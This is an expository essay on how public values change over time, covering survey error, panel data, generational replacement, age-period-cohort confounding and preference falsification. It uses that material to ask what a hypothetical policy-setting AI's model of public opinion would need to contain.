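# How Public Values Change, and What a Governing AI's Model of Them Would Need

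## The task of modeling a public whose values change

Anyone who governs has to infer what the public values from indirect evidence, such as survey answers, votes, complaints and protests, and then act on that judgment. A governing AI, meaning an AI system that sets or administers public policy using a model of what people value, would do the same. No state currently governs this way. The design question is what such a model would have to contain before a government could reasonably rely on it.

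A public is hard to model mainly because its values change, sometimes over generations and sometimes within a few years. Survey results also change for reasons unrelated to values, so a model has to distinguish real change from error. The cause of a real change matters too, because it affects whether the change will last or spread.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the most ambitious form of the idea, a single AI system that infers the preferences of all humans, combines them into one measure of social welfare and optimizes it. The paper argues that the computation is intractable, that no developer able to build such a system has an incentive to make it impartial, and that the attempt would concentrate immense power. It proposes instead many AI systems, each bound by standards that the affected parties have agreed on for that system's role.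 The objections weigh less against a system with a narrow remit, such as one city's housing rules. The alternative also leaves the modeling problem in place, because someone still has to find out what the parties endorse and whether they still endorse it ten years later.

### Values, attitudes, preferences and norms

A value is a lasting view about what matters or what is right. Schwartz (2022), whose psychological theory distinguishes ten basic personal values, notes that values apply across situations, whereas attitudes and norms usually concern specific actions or objects. People also rank their values, and most decisions require trading off several of them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes four layers of preference: values, the most abstract, then commitments tied to identity, practical goals and short-term wants.

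For a landlord who holds tradition dear, tradition is a value. If she dislikes the thought of an unmarried couple in her flat, she has an attitude, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes as a favorable or unfavorable feeling toward a particular object. If she would rather let the flat to a married couple than to an unmarried one, she has a preference, which the same encyclopedia's *Preferences* (2006) defines as one party's subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another.

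A norm is a pattern of behavior that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to approve of it. A landlord is following a norm if she turns unmarried couples away only because she thinks other landlords do and would disapprove if she didn't, whatever her own attitude. Her belief about the others is a perceived norm, and it may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on norms describes a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. An administrator who asked these landlords only about their colleagues would have wrongly concluded that the group was divided.

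Preferences can also change while values stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes a person who buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well stop preferring that toothpaste, though she cares about her teeth as much as before. The answer to a single survey question is therefore weak evidence of someone's values. The model needs repeated answers to several questions that involve the same value, and some record of what people believe about the facts.

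### State, observation and the rule of change

Statisticians handle hidden quantities of this kind with a two-layer model. The state is the model's description of the population, for instance that 52% of adults support a measure this month. An observation is evidence of the state from a survey, vote or protest. A rule of change connects the state at one time with the state at the next. Noise is variation whose size and spread the model describes but whose cause it does not explain.

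*Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (Han, Gelman and Vehtari, 2025) describes the structure of *The Economist*'s forecasting model for American presidential elections. The hidden state is the level of support for each candidate in each part of the country on each day. The rule of change is a random walk, in which support on one day equals support on the neighboring day plus a small random step, and support tends to move together in places with similar populations. The observations are polls, each with sampling error and further errors that depend on the polling firm, whether it reached people by phone or online, and whether it asked all adults or only likely voters.

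Polling firms have trouble reaching the same kinds of people, so they can all be wrong in the same direction. This is partly why public polls in 2016 understated support for one candidate in several key states. Averaging more polls does not remove a shared error, and Han and colleagues point out that its size can't be estimated from the polls of a single campaign. Election forecasters can check their estimates against the vote count, but most values have no equivalent count, so a shared error in a governing AI's model could go uncorrected for decades.

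The rule a model uses for how values change over time is a substantive assumption. *From Noisy News Sentiment Scores to Interpretable Temporal Dynamics* (2026) models the tone of news coverage as a hidden quantity that is always drawn back toward a long-run mean. The fewer articles a period has, the more the model's estimate depends on this rule rather than on the data. The rule may suit news, but a model that applied it to public values would predict that even lasting shifts will fade, most strongly where survey data are sparse.

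### The fixed-preference model and its error

The simplest model is a fixed-preference model, which assumes that people's values stay constant and treats every change in the data as error or as new information about those values. If the true level of support is constant, each survey result equals that level plus random error. The best estimate is then the average of all surveys, weighted by their size, and its margin of error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the total number of respondents.

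Suppose that support for some measure rises evenly from 30% to 60% over twenty years, and that an agency surveys 1,000 people at the start and every year after, with each survey happening to match the true figure exactly. These numbers are invented. The table uses the usual 95% margin of error.

| Year | True support | Model's estimate | Stated margin of error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
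| 0 | 30% | 30% | ±2.8 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 45% | 37.5% | ±0.9 points | 7.5 points |
| 20 | 60% | 45% | ±0.7 points | 15 points |

The model's stated margin of error shrinks even as its estimate falls further behind true support. By year 20, its error is more than twenty times that margin. The measure gains majority support during the fourteenth year, but if the trend continued, the model would not show a majority until the twenty-seventh, when true support would have reached 70%.

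A careful analyst would notice that surveys running from 30% to 60% vary far more than samples of 1,000 should. The analyst could keep assuming constancy and conclude that the surveys are less accurate than advertised. That widens the margin in year 20 to about four points, which still leaves 60% far outside it. The order of the surveys is a better clue, because nearly all the early ones fall below the average and nearly all the late ones above it. Independent errors would hardly ever line up by date like that.

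Ordinary practice in AI comes close to treating people's values as fixed. Direct preference optimization, a common way to train language models on pairs of answers that people have ranked, ignores when each person gave a judgment. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, observe that such methods treat a drift in preferences as noise and give outdated judgments the same weight as fresh ones. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, find that work on AI for moral decisions also overlooks change, as developers typically collect people's judgments only once.

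*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) makes a serious case for this assumption. It proposes that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behavior by changes in prices and incomes. Stigler and Becker objected that saying "tastes changed" ends an inquiry without explaining anything. For example, a person who hears a lot of good music comes to want more of it. They explain this without a change in taste by arguing that practice makes each hour of listening more rewarding, so its effective price falls. They offered the assumption of stable tastes as a rule of method, to be judged by its results.

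The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives four arguments that preferences change. Many successful explanations of behavior rely on preference change, for example through imitation, parental influence or habit. Wants vary with hormones, blood sugar and age. Most people remember having wanted different things. And ideas such as self-restraint or the refinement of taste make little sense unless preferences can change. The dispute matters less to an administrator than it seems, because Stigler and Becker hold constant some deep tastes that no survey measures, and they expect choices to move as conditions do. Their theory gives no reason to hold survey answers constant, as the averaging model does. Their demand for a further explanation whenever someone says "values changed" still applies.

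Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, arguing that most alignment methods assume preferences are static and asocial, meaning independent of other people's preferences and of social norms. They accept both assumptions over short periods and in narrow settings. Over longer periods, preferences change because people adapt to what is available to them, drift, learn, reflect, or deliberately take up a new way of life. One repair keeps a fixed target and treats all change as people discovering what they wanted all along. This works for learning but fails for someone who has stopped wanting what an oppressive environment put out of reach, since the new preference is no better informed than the old one. The asocial assumption does more damage to a model of a whole public. If each person's view depends on what others do, the model can't simply add up separate individuals, and a small change in a few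 people can change the views of many.

### Giving recent data more weight

An obvious remedy is to give older data less weight. Son and colleagues multiply the weight of each judgment by a fixed factor for every step of its age. With a factor of 0.9, a judgment ten steps older than another counts about a third as much. They created artificial drift in the training data, in some tests by switching the scoring system that labeled the preferred answers. Their method clearly outperformed methods that ignore time when preferences drifted, and did no worse when preferences stayed the same.

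Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, work out how far behind such a model runs. Their AI assistant updates its estimate M of a person's values V by the rule

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t),

where the learning rate λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest information. If values drift at a steady speed v, the gap between values and estimate settles at v/λ. The assistant in their model can also pull its user's values toward its own estimate, but the strength of that pull does not affect the size of this gap. The work is mathematics and simulation, with no data on real people.

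In the invented example, v is 1.5 points a year. With a learning rate of 0.3, the lag levels off at 5 points, whereas the plain average is 15 points behind by year 20 and still falling further behind. With a rate of 0.1, the lag eventually reaches 15 points, so the estimate barely improves on the plain average within the twenty years. A higher rate also makes the estimate more sensitive to errors in the latest survey. At 0.3, the estimate is about as precise as an average of five or six surveys, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

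Sudden change is harder to track. Suppose support has stood at 45% for years and jumps to 60% between two surveys. With a learning rate of 0.3, the estimate gives no warning of the jump and then needs five annual updates to come within three points of 60%. Tomašev and colleagues suggest raising the learning rate after a shock, though they warn that rapid adjustment could make the estimate oscillate. In their simulation, the trigger is the distance between people's values and the values that would best suit their circumstances, which no survey measures. A real system would have to use its own forecast errors as the trigger, and those appear only after the jump.

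Recency weighting also doesn't identify why opinion changed. A jump from 45% to 60% might follow a shocking event whose effect will fade within months. It might also mean that people have stopped a long-standing practice of preference falsification, in which social pressure leads them to publicly state views that differ from their private ones. The survey series would look the same in both cases, but the sensible policy would differ.

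### Mechanisms and noise

Social scientists have studied five mechanisms that could fill this gap. In a norm cascade, each person who abandons a norm makes it easier for the next to do so, and a norm that looked stable collapses quickly. When a committed minority that refuses to follow a norm grows past a certain share of people, called the tipping point, everyone else can follow without further pressure. Contact between groups can change what their members think of one another. Generational replacement shifts the average view as older people die and younger ones grow up, even if nobody changes their mind. Protest can win people over or put them off, and an event or image that provokes enough outrage, called a moral shock, can lead them to join a cause or reconsider a view.

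These mechanisms produce different patterns in the data, and only some of them resemble steady drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on norms describes the abrupt end of established norms as poorly understood. It also notes that harm alone is not enough to end a norm, since corruption can persist even when it pushes a society to the brink of collapse. A model that predicted change wherever a norm had become harmful would raise many false alarms.

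A movement in opinion that a model treats as noise may still have a cause, but the model leaves it out. This is safe when such movements are small and independent of one another, so that they cancel out over many observations. *Dislike of general opinion makes for tight elections* (2024) shows that a short series of polls may contain little besides noise. Over the last 20 days of an election, the polls varied with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, slightly less than sampling error alone would produce with 1,000 respondents. To separate opinion from error, the paper assumes that real opinion carries over from one poll to the next and that polling error does not. The first assumption is reasonable, but the second conflicts with the shared and lasting errors that Han and colleagues build into their model. A lasting error would be counted as real opinion, so a governing AI would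 need a further check, such as surveys run by different methods.

Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow legitimate changes, which come from reflection or new values, and ignore those that come from fatigue or wandering attention. Survey answers alone rarely show what caused a change.

Studies measure opinion on different scales, so to compare how strong mechanisms are, researchers often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. If feelings toward a minority, rated from 0 to 100, have a standard deviation of 25 points, a program that raises the average by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The same 5 points would be an effect of 0.5 if the standard deviation were only 10. The votes gained from a given effect also depend on the starting level of support. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations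 raises support from 50% to about 58%, but from 10% to only about 14%.

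## Separating unstable answers, changed minds and generational replacement

Some of the change in a survey series comes from people whose views have stayed the same but who answer a repeated question differently because it was hard or they were tired. Some comes from people who have changed their minds, and the rest comes from generational replacement. Unstable answers tend to revert at the next survey, changed minds tend to last, and replacement can slowly shift the average for decades. A model that can't separate the three will forecast poorly even when its estimate of today's opinion is right.

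### Instability in single answers

Keswani and colleagues measured unstable answers to a hard moral question by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including dependent children, past violent crimes, time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. Every session contained 60 such pairs. Six of them came up twice in each session, with the facts and the patients' positions shuffled so that people would not recognize them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were spread over up to two weeks.

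On average, these 404 people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. A person's two answers to the same question will differ more often than that. For example, if departures are independent, someone who departs from her usual choice 10% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 18% of the time.

People answered most consistently when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient. They wavered more on pairs they found difficult, and those who weighed many facts wavered more than those who relied on a few. A model of public values therefore needs a separate instability rate for each question, and the rate should be high for questions that involve real trade-offs.

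To see whether people had also changed how they decided, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how well the models from different sessions agreed. Agreement declined as the gap between sessions grew, but only weakly (a correlation of −0.12). They then divided participants at the median on both measures, so "unstable" here means only less stable than half the group:

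| Answers | Decision rule | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the facts they thought most important |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Narrowed in the same way, from a more complex start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many facts, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed many facts and kept changing how much each one counted |

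The narrowing could come from fatigue or from people working out what they think. The inconsistent group might be answering carelessly or judging each case on its own. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices can't distinguish between these explanations, and that researchers must also ask people for their reasons. Instability matters for prediction, because a model trained on one person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both.

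The participants were laypeople judging invented patients over days, so the results give little idea of how values change over years. They do show how much answers can vary when values have had little time to change.

Instability of this kind partly cancels out in a large sample, but it also distorts the average. Suppose everyone has a settled view but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time. If 40% of the public supports a measure, the survey will show 42%, and if 60% supports it, 58%. A real rise of 20 points then looks like a rise of 16. An agency could correct for this by repeating a few questions within one interview, as Keswani and colleagues did, because very few people's values change within an hour.

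### What a third interview adds

In a panel survey, researchers interview the same people several times. If there are only two interviews, a person who switches from "no" to "yes" might have changed her mind or given an answer in one interview that didn't reflect her view. A third interview helps because a change of mind should persist, while a mistaken answer usually shouldn't recur.

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) tests two accounts of how people answer survey questions against each other. In the settled account, each person has a fixed baseline, and each answer is that baseline plus a temporary disturbance. In the updating account, each answer is the previous one plus the effect of whatever has happened since, so changes carry forward. If someone answers 2 and then 4 on a five-point scale, the best guess for her third answer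 is 3 (the average) under the settled account and 4 (her latest answer) under the updating account.

One equation covers both cases:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's three answers, and E(y₃) is the expected third answer. The weight φ sets how much the second answer counts in the prediction relative to the first. At φ = 0.5 both count equally, which fits settled views. As φ rises toward 1, the first answer counts for less, which fits lasting change. The weight β measures consistency, and it is 0 if people answer at random and approaches 1 if the earlier answers predict the third one well. The constant α accounts for any shift that everyone shares.

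Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The survey ran three panels between 2006 and 2014, each with three interviews about two years apart. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the items, and for most items φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

Their example is a question on whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, would repeat their second answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the excess of 18 people, under 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

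That count is probably too low. If everyone who truly changed kept the new answer, and half of the others repeated theirs by chance, it would take 37 true changers to produce the 147. Those 37 are still only 1.6% of the sample. A model that treated every changed answer as a changed mind would misclassify about 220 of the 257 people.

Kiley and Vaisey estimated that lasting change affected less than 1% of people on most items and no more than 5% on any. For trust in other people in general and for political ideology, evidence of updating disappeared after age 30. On a few other items, such as whether aging parents should live with their children, older people updated more than younger people, perhaps because they now faced the question themselves.

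The exceptions included all six items about gay rights, which showed updating, and habits with some outside support, such as going to church, where new friends help to keep the habit going. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ. It was 0.95 in the panel in which the president changed between the first two interviews, and 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within one presidency. People's answers changed lastingly because the question now referred to a different administration, and their standards for judging a government may not have changed. A model needs a record of what each question referred to when it was asked, so that it doesn't count a change of government as a change in values.

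A year later, the same two sociologists repeated the work in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley 2021), using a method that fits all three answers at once. They treated each item in each panel separately, which turned the 183 items into 536 datasets. Settled views fitted best in 71% of these and updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only reading a newspaper, going to bars and keeping a gun at home showed updating in every panel. Another 58 items looked settled in at least one panel and updating in at least one other. Some of these differences are chance, but some probably reflect events, so a model shouldn't permanently label each issue as settled or updating.

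Other researchers have put more weight on change in adulthood. Lersch, in *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), found strong support for lasting change throughout life, though the changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, attributed the disagreement to method, arguing that researchers had tested whether people change when they should have measured how much. They found that change within a person was common but generally small across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries.

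A small rate of change can still matter to a government. If 1% of the public changes its mind every two years, always in the same direction, opinion moves by ten points in twenty years. A four-year panel could easily miss this shift.

### Where panels mislead

Kiley and Vaisey's equation detects people changing relative to one another, but it can miss a change that the whole public makes together. If an event shifts everyone's views by the same amount in the same direction, the constant α absorbs the whole shift and φ does not change.

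This seems to have happened with marijuana. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating on legalization and concluded that generational replacement had driven most of the change. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Keskintürk, 2024) gives the full pattern of answers from 2,148 people in the same panels. Support for legalization was 44% in the first interview, 46% in the second and 51% in the third. A panel follows the same people throughout, so many adults had changed their minds, and replacement can't explain any of the rise.

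Measurement error is also a problem, because a misheard question looks just like a temporary change of view and pulls φ toward 0.5. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge both problems and advise treating the method as a search for any sign of lasting change, which means it can't precisely estimate how much there is.

Vaisey and Keskintürk asked what else researchers can learn from a three-interview panel. They simulated 2,100 combinations of how many people changed, how far they moved and in which direction, and compared each with the real answers. For marijuana, the plausible combinations were fairly similar, with about 25% to 35% of people becoming more favorable by 0.7 to 1 standard deviation. For abortion on request, where overall support hardly moved, almost any combination fitted, from perhaps a tenth of people changing a great deal to everyone changing a little.

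They also tested whether a panel can show which individuals changed. For abortion, a simple rule identified only 21% of the people who had really changed, even when the researchers knew the process that had generated the data. It correctly cleared 83% of those who had not. If 200 people in a panel of 1,000 had changed, the rule would find about 40 of them and wrongly flag nearly 140 others. A governing AI that treated people differently because of these flags would be wrong about most of the people flagged.

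More interviews help somewhat. In a panel of 213 people interviewed 17 times over 34 weeks about spending on immigration control, the plausible combinations narrowed again, to between 50% and 80% of people moving by about half a standard deviation. Across the three cases, though, only 17% to 54% of true changers were correctly identified.

### The arithmetic of generational replacement

Public opinion can change even if most adults hold settled views on most subjects, because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. The sociologist Karl Mannheim argued in the 1920s that events in youth have a lasting effect on a generation. In 1965 the demographer Norman Ryder made the birth cohort, meaning people born in the same years, a basic unit for studying social change. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart later applied the idea to values. He argued that people who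 grew up in postwar prosperity cared more about self-expression and less about economic security than their parents did, and kept those priorities as they aged.

Cohort replacement is the effect of generational replacement on the population average. Within-cohort change is change in the average view of people born in the same years. In 1989 the sociologist Glen Firebaugh devised a simple way to estimate the two from ordinary repeated surveys, which interview different people each time. The analyst fits a straight-line regression that predicts each person's answer from the year of the survey and the person's year of birth, and then does two multiplications:

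within-cohort change = (effect of one survey year) × (years between first and last survey)

cohort replacement = (effect of one birth year) × (rise in the average birth year)

Suppose support for a measure rises by 0.8 points a year among people born at the same time, and is 0.5 points higher for each later year of birth. Suppose also that over twenty years the average birth year of the adult population rises by 14 years, not 20, because the population is getting older. Within-cohort change then adds 0.8 × 20 = 16 points and generational replacement adds 0.5 × 14 = 7 points, so support rises by 23 points.

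The best-known application of this method is to attitudes toward same-sex marriage in the United States. *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006* (Baunach 2011) attributed about two-thirds of the decline in opposition to within-cohort change and about one-third to replacement. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller 2021) applied the method to a related question over a longer period. The share of Americans who told the General Social Survey that sex between two adults of the same sex is "not wrong at all" rose from 12% in 1973 to 58% in 2018. The table gives the paper's results in percentage points. The totals for the two later periods are calculated from the percentage shares it reports.

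| Period | Within-cohort change | Cohort replacement | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 | +3.5 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 | about +17 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 | about +27 |

The two parts don't add up to the total because opinion did not move in a straight line, and the fit is worst in the first period. Even so, that period suggests that a flat trend can hide changes in public opinion. Acceptance barely moved for almost two decades, apparently because younger, more tolerant cohorts were arriving while existing cohorts grew less tolerant. When existing cohorts began to grow more tolerant, the two changes added together and acceptance rose quickly.

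A forecast made in 2002 from generational replacement alone would have predicted about 8 points of the 27-point change that followed. Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* reports that support for same-sex marriage itself rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. That is an average of 17 points a decade, which is faster than replacement can work. The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes* puts support in 2013 at 31% among people born from 1928 to 1945 and at 70% among those born after 1980. Even if the younger group replaced a fifth of all adults within ten years, that 39-point gap would add only about 8 points to national support.

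In the same article's figures for 2003, support was 17% in the older group and 51% in the younger one. Support changed a lot in both groups over the next ten years, although many members of the younger group were still children in 2003. Lee and Mutz (2018) avoid that problem in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* by following a nationally representative panel from 2008 to 2016. They also conclude that opinion changed too quickly for generational replacement alone to explain it.

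This case is famous partly because it is unusual. Kiley and Vaisey found no updating on more than half of the items about gender, race, family, sexual morality and civil liberties. If adults' views on these subjects are settled, lasting change in the national average has to come mostly from generational replacement. Vaisey and Omar Lizardo had earlier found that most beliefs stay fairly stable within cohorts, which also points to replacement. The marijuana case is a reason for some caution about both conclusions, but replacement is still a reasonable starting assumption for an issue that is not in the news.

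Attitudes to abortion fit neither pattern. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* reports minimal differences between American generations and larger ones between survey years. Opinion became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal for much of the 1990s and sharply more conservative around 2000, and has drifted in a liberal direction since. Generational replacement can do little to change overall opinion when the generations agree. Unlike the shifts on same-sex marriage, these shifts did not last.

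People with settled views can still show shared swings of this kind, because an event can push everyone away from their baselines at the same time. Like the shared polling errors described earlier, such a swing doesn't average out in a large sample.

Attitudes also change unevenly within a cohort. *Discourse of Generations*, a study of opinion on same-sex marriage, finds that a cohort's influence on a person depends on that person's social position within it. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics, the estimated effect of replacement over the full period fell by 46%. Younger cohorts were more accepting partly because they differed in these other ways. A forecast that each new cohort will be more liberal than the last therefore depends on those other trends continuing.

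### Why age, period and cohort can't be fully separated

Researchers usually distinguish three sources of change. An age effect comes from growing older, a period effect from events that affect everyone at the time, and a cohort effect from the conditions in which people grew up. A person's age equals the current year minus the year of birth, so analysts have to estimate three effects from only two real variables, as Vaisey (2023) explains in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*.

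In the worked example, Firebaugh's regression gave 0.8 points for each survey year and 0.5 for each birth year, and it left age out. An analyst can add an effect of age, adjust the other two numbers to compensate, and fit every survey exactly as well as before. The table shows three such versions. Its last column gives a forecast for the following twenty years, assuming that the period effect stops and the population keeps aging at the same pace, so that the average birth year rises by 14 and the average age by 6.

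| Version | Points per calendar year | Points per birth year | Points per year of age | Next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age has no effect | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | +7 |
| Cohort has no effect | 1.3 | 0 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Period has no effect | 0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | +23 |

In the second version, young people are more supportive only because they are young, and they will become less supportive as they age. In the third, people become more supportive throughout their lives, and current events have no effect. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the three versions, since they all predict identical survey results up to the present. Kranjac and Wagmiller acknowledge that Firebaugh's method doesn't solve this problem, because its replacement component mixes cohort effects with age effects and its within-cohort component mixes period effects with age effects. A panel removes replacement by following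 the same people, but they all age a year with each calendar year, so age and period effects remain mixed.

Analysts get around this by adding an assumption from outside the data, such as that age has no effect or that its effect follows a particular curve. *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024) describes all such strategies as a kind of arbitrary compromise. Some assumptions are still more believable than others. The second version, for instance, requires each cohort to grow steadily less supportive with age in uneventful periods, and a researcher could look for that pattern in an uneventful decade or in another country.

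The ambiguity affects only steady trends. If support jumps in one year among people of every age, aging can't be the cause, because everyone is only one year older. The data can also show when a cohort departs from the trend across neighboring cohorts. The sociologist James Davis looked for such departures in 28 attitudes from the General Social Survey and found that Americans who turned 16 in the 1960s were more liberal than the long-term trend predicted. A model can identify the effects of sudden events and distinctive generations from the data, but for steady trends it has to keep several explanations and report how much their forecasts differ.

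### Topics that are hard to discuss

It would help to predict which opinions will change through generational replacement. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey proposed that these are opinions on issues people find hard to talk about. People may be less willing to revise them because the opinions are central to their worldview, or because they rarely discuss these issues and so seldom learn that others think differently.

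To test this they took 56 questions that the World Values Survey had asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. They then asked 802 people from those countries to rate how difficult most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each one. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide ranked near the top in most places. For every question in every country they calculated a ratio, τ:

τ = (variation in answers explained by birth cohort alone) ÷ (variation explained by cohort and survey year together)

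A τ near 1 means that allowing cohorts to change over time adds almost nothing to the explanation. In artificial examples, τ was 0.98 when all change came from generational replacement and 0.07 when cohorts started out alike and changed together.

Topics that are harder to discuss tended to have a higher τ in all eight countries. In both Mexico and Sweden, τ was about 0.15 higher for each standard deviation increase in difficulty. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey say the effect is not large, and found no clear link between a topic's difficulty and how much opinion on it changes overall.

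The ratio τ measures how well birth cohort explains differences between people, and a wide gap between generations raises it even when the trend comes mainly from people changing their minds. So a τ of about 0.67 for American views on whether homosexuality is justifiable doesn't necessarily contradict Baunach's finding that two-thirds of the change in a closely related attitude came from within cohorts. The pattern for hard topics may also partly reflect wider gaps between generations on those topics. The ratings came from online volunteers, and the eight countries don't include India, China or any country with a Muslim majority. People may also hide their real views on these topics from interviewers. For now, difficulty of discussion justifies a slight lean toward generational replacement in a model's starting assumptions, but data on the particular issue should easily override it.

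### An age structure and separate rates of change

The first requirement for a model is an estimate of support for each birth cohort. It should calculate national support as the average of these estimates, weighted by each cohort's share of adults. Demographers can project those shares well because nearly everyone who will turn 18 in the next seventeen years is already alive, though migration is the main uncertainty. With these projections, the model can forecast the effect of generational replacement with little extra work. The forecast is weakest for the newest cohort, whose views have to be assumed until its members enter the surveys. Surveying 16- and 17-year-olds would give some early evidence of those views.

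Dividing the public by age makes the estimates for each group less precise. A survey of 1,000 people split into ten cohorts has about 100 in each, with a margin of error of around 10 points. The model has to estimate each cohort's views partly from the answers of neighboring cohorts, much as the election model described earlier estimates each place partly from places with similar populations.

The model also needs separate rates for temporary and lasting change, which the single learning rate that Tomašev and colleagues analyze can't provide. Temporary change belongs with the observations and includes both individual slips, which largely cancel out, and shared swings, which don't. Lasting change belongs in the rule for how each cohort changes. For most issues, the rate of lasting change should start close to zero, though somewhat higher for people under 30, and the model should be able to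 raise it quickly when an issue becomes prominent.

Each rate requires different data. Questions repeated within one interview show how often individuals slip when answering. A panel with more than three interviews shows how often people change their views lastingly, as long as the analyst also checks whether the whole panel has moved together. Large surveys of new respondents show how the cohorts differ.

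A model that set the rate at which people lastingly change their minds to zero would have missed most of the change in attitudes to same-sex relationships. Fixing that rate at its 2002 to 2018 level would also have been a mistake, because support for same-sex marriage slipped after 2022.

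## Modeling private views, public speech and norm cascades

Panels and repeated surveys can separate lasting change from unstable answers only if people say what they think. On sensitive subjects many people don't, and they tend to shade their answers in the same direction, which creates another shared error. A model of such subjects must separate what people privately think, what they say in public and what they believe others think. These invented figures show why it needs all three.

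| Town | Privately support a reform | Publicly support it | Average guess of others' private support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 70% | 20% | 70% |

An agency that recorded only public statements would treat the towns alike. In town A the reform has few supporters, and only persuasion could change that. In town B most people support it but think they are in a small minority, so publishing an anonymous poll might change what they say. The same poll would do little in town C, where people already know their neighbors agree but keep quiet for some other reason, such as an employer who fires reformers.

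Town B is a case of pluralistic ignorance. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) uses the term for situations in which most people share a view, wrongly think the majority disagrees, and act against their own view as a result. Preference falsification occurs in both B and C, but only people in B also misjudge each other.

### Why people hide their views

The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolution on preference falsification. In Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, each person has a private preference x between 0 (fully for the government) and 1 (fully for the opposition), which is the position she would take in a secret ballot. In public she sides with one or the other. Her reputation benefits more from a side the more people publicly support it, and her integrity suffers more the further her public stand is from x. She ignores how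 much better the country might be under the opposition, because her one voice will hardly affect the outcome. She sides with the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here S is the share of people she expects to side with the opposition, F and f are the reputational rewards from the opposition and the government, and N is the value of integrity. The formula relates her private view (x), her public speech (her choice of side) and the perceived norm (S).

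Suppose, as a simple invented case, that integrity is worth 1 − (distance from x) and reputation is worth r times the share of people on one's side. She then speaks out once S passes

½ − (x − ½)/r

If r is 1, a firm opponent of the government with x = 0.9 speaks out when she expects 10% of people to do so. If social pressure doubles, so that r is 2, she waits for 30%. Even the most committed opponent, with x = 1, waits for 25%, so nobody goes first. The government then appears to have unanimous support, even though no one's private view has changed.

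The formula also applies to people who like the government. With r at 1, someone with x = 0.2 will publicly join the opposition once he expects 80% of people to be on that side. A successful cascade can therefore make public opposition larger than private opposition, with the government's supporters now hiding their views.

Kuran's main evidence is that major revolutions surprised well-informed people. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. But this surprise is weak evidence that people had been hiding their discontent, because a rapid change in private views would also have surprised observers. Deciding between these explanations requires a record of what people privately thought at the time.

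### Eastern Europe in 1989

Kuran published the theory in April 1989, a few months before the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and later applied it to their collapse. For decades, millions of dissatisfied citizens had publicly supported these governments, and some had condemned dissidents they privately admired. When the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev visited East Berlin that October, crowds chanted his nickname and the police held back. Larger demonstrations followed, and the Berlin Wall opened on November 9. Protest became safer with each person who joined, and the fall of one government made it look less dangerous in neighboring countries.

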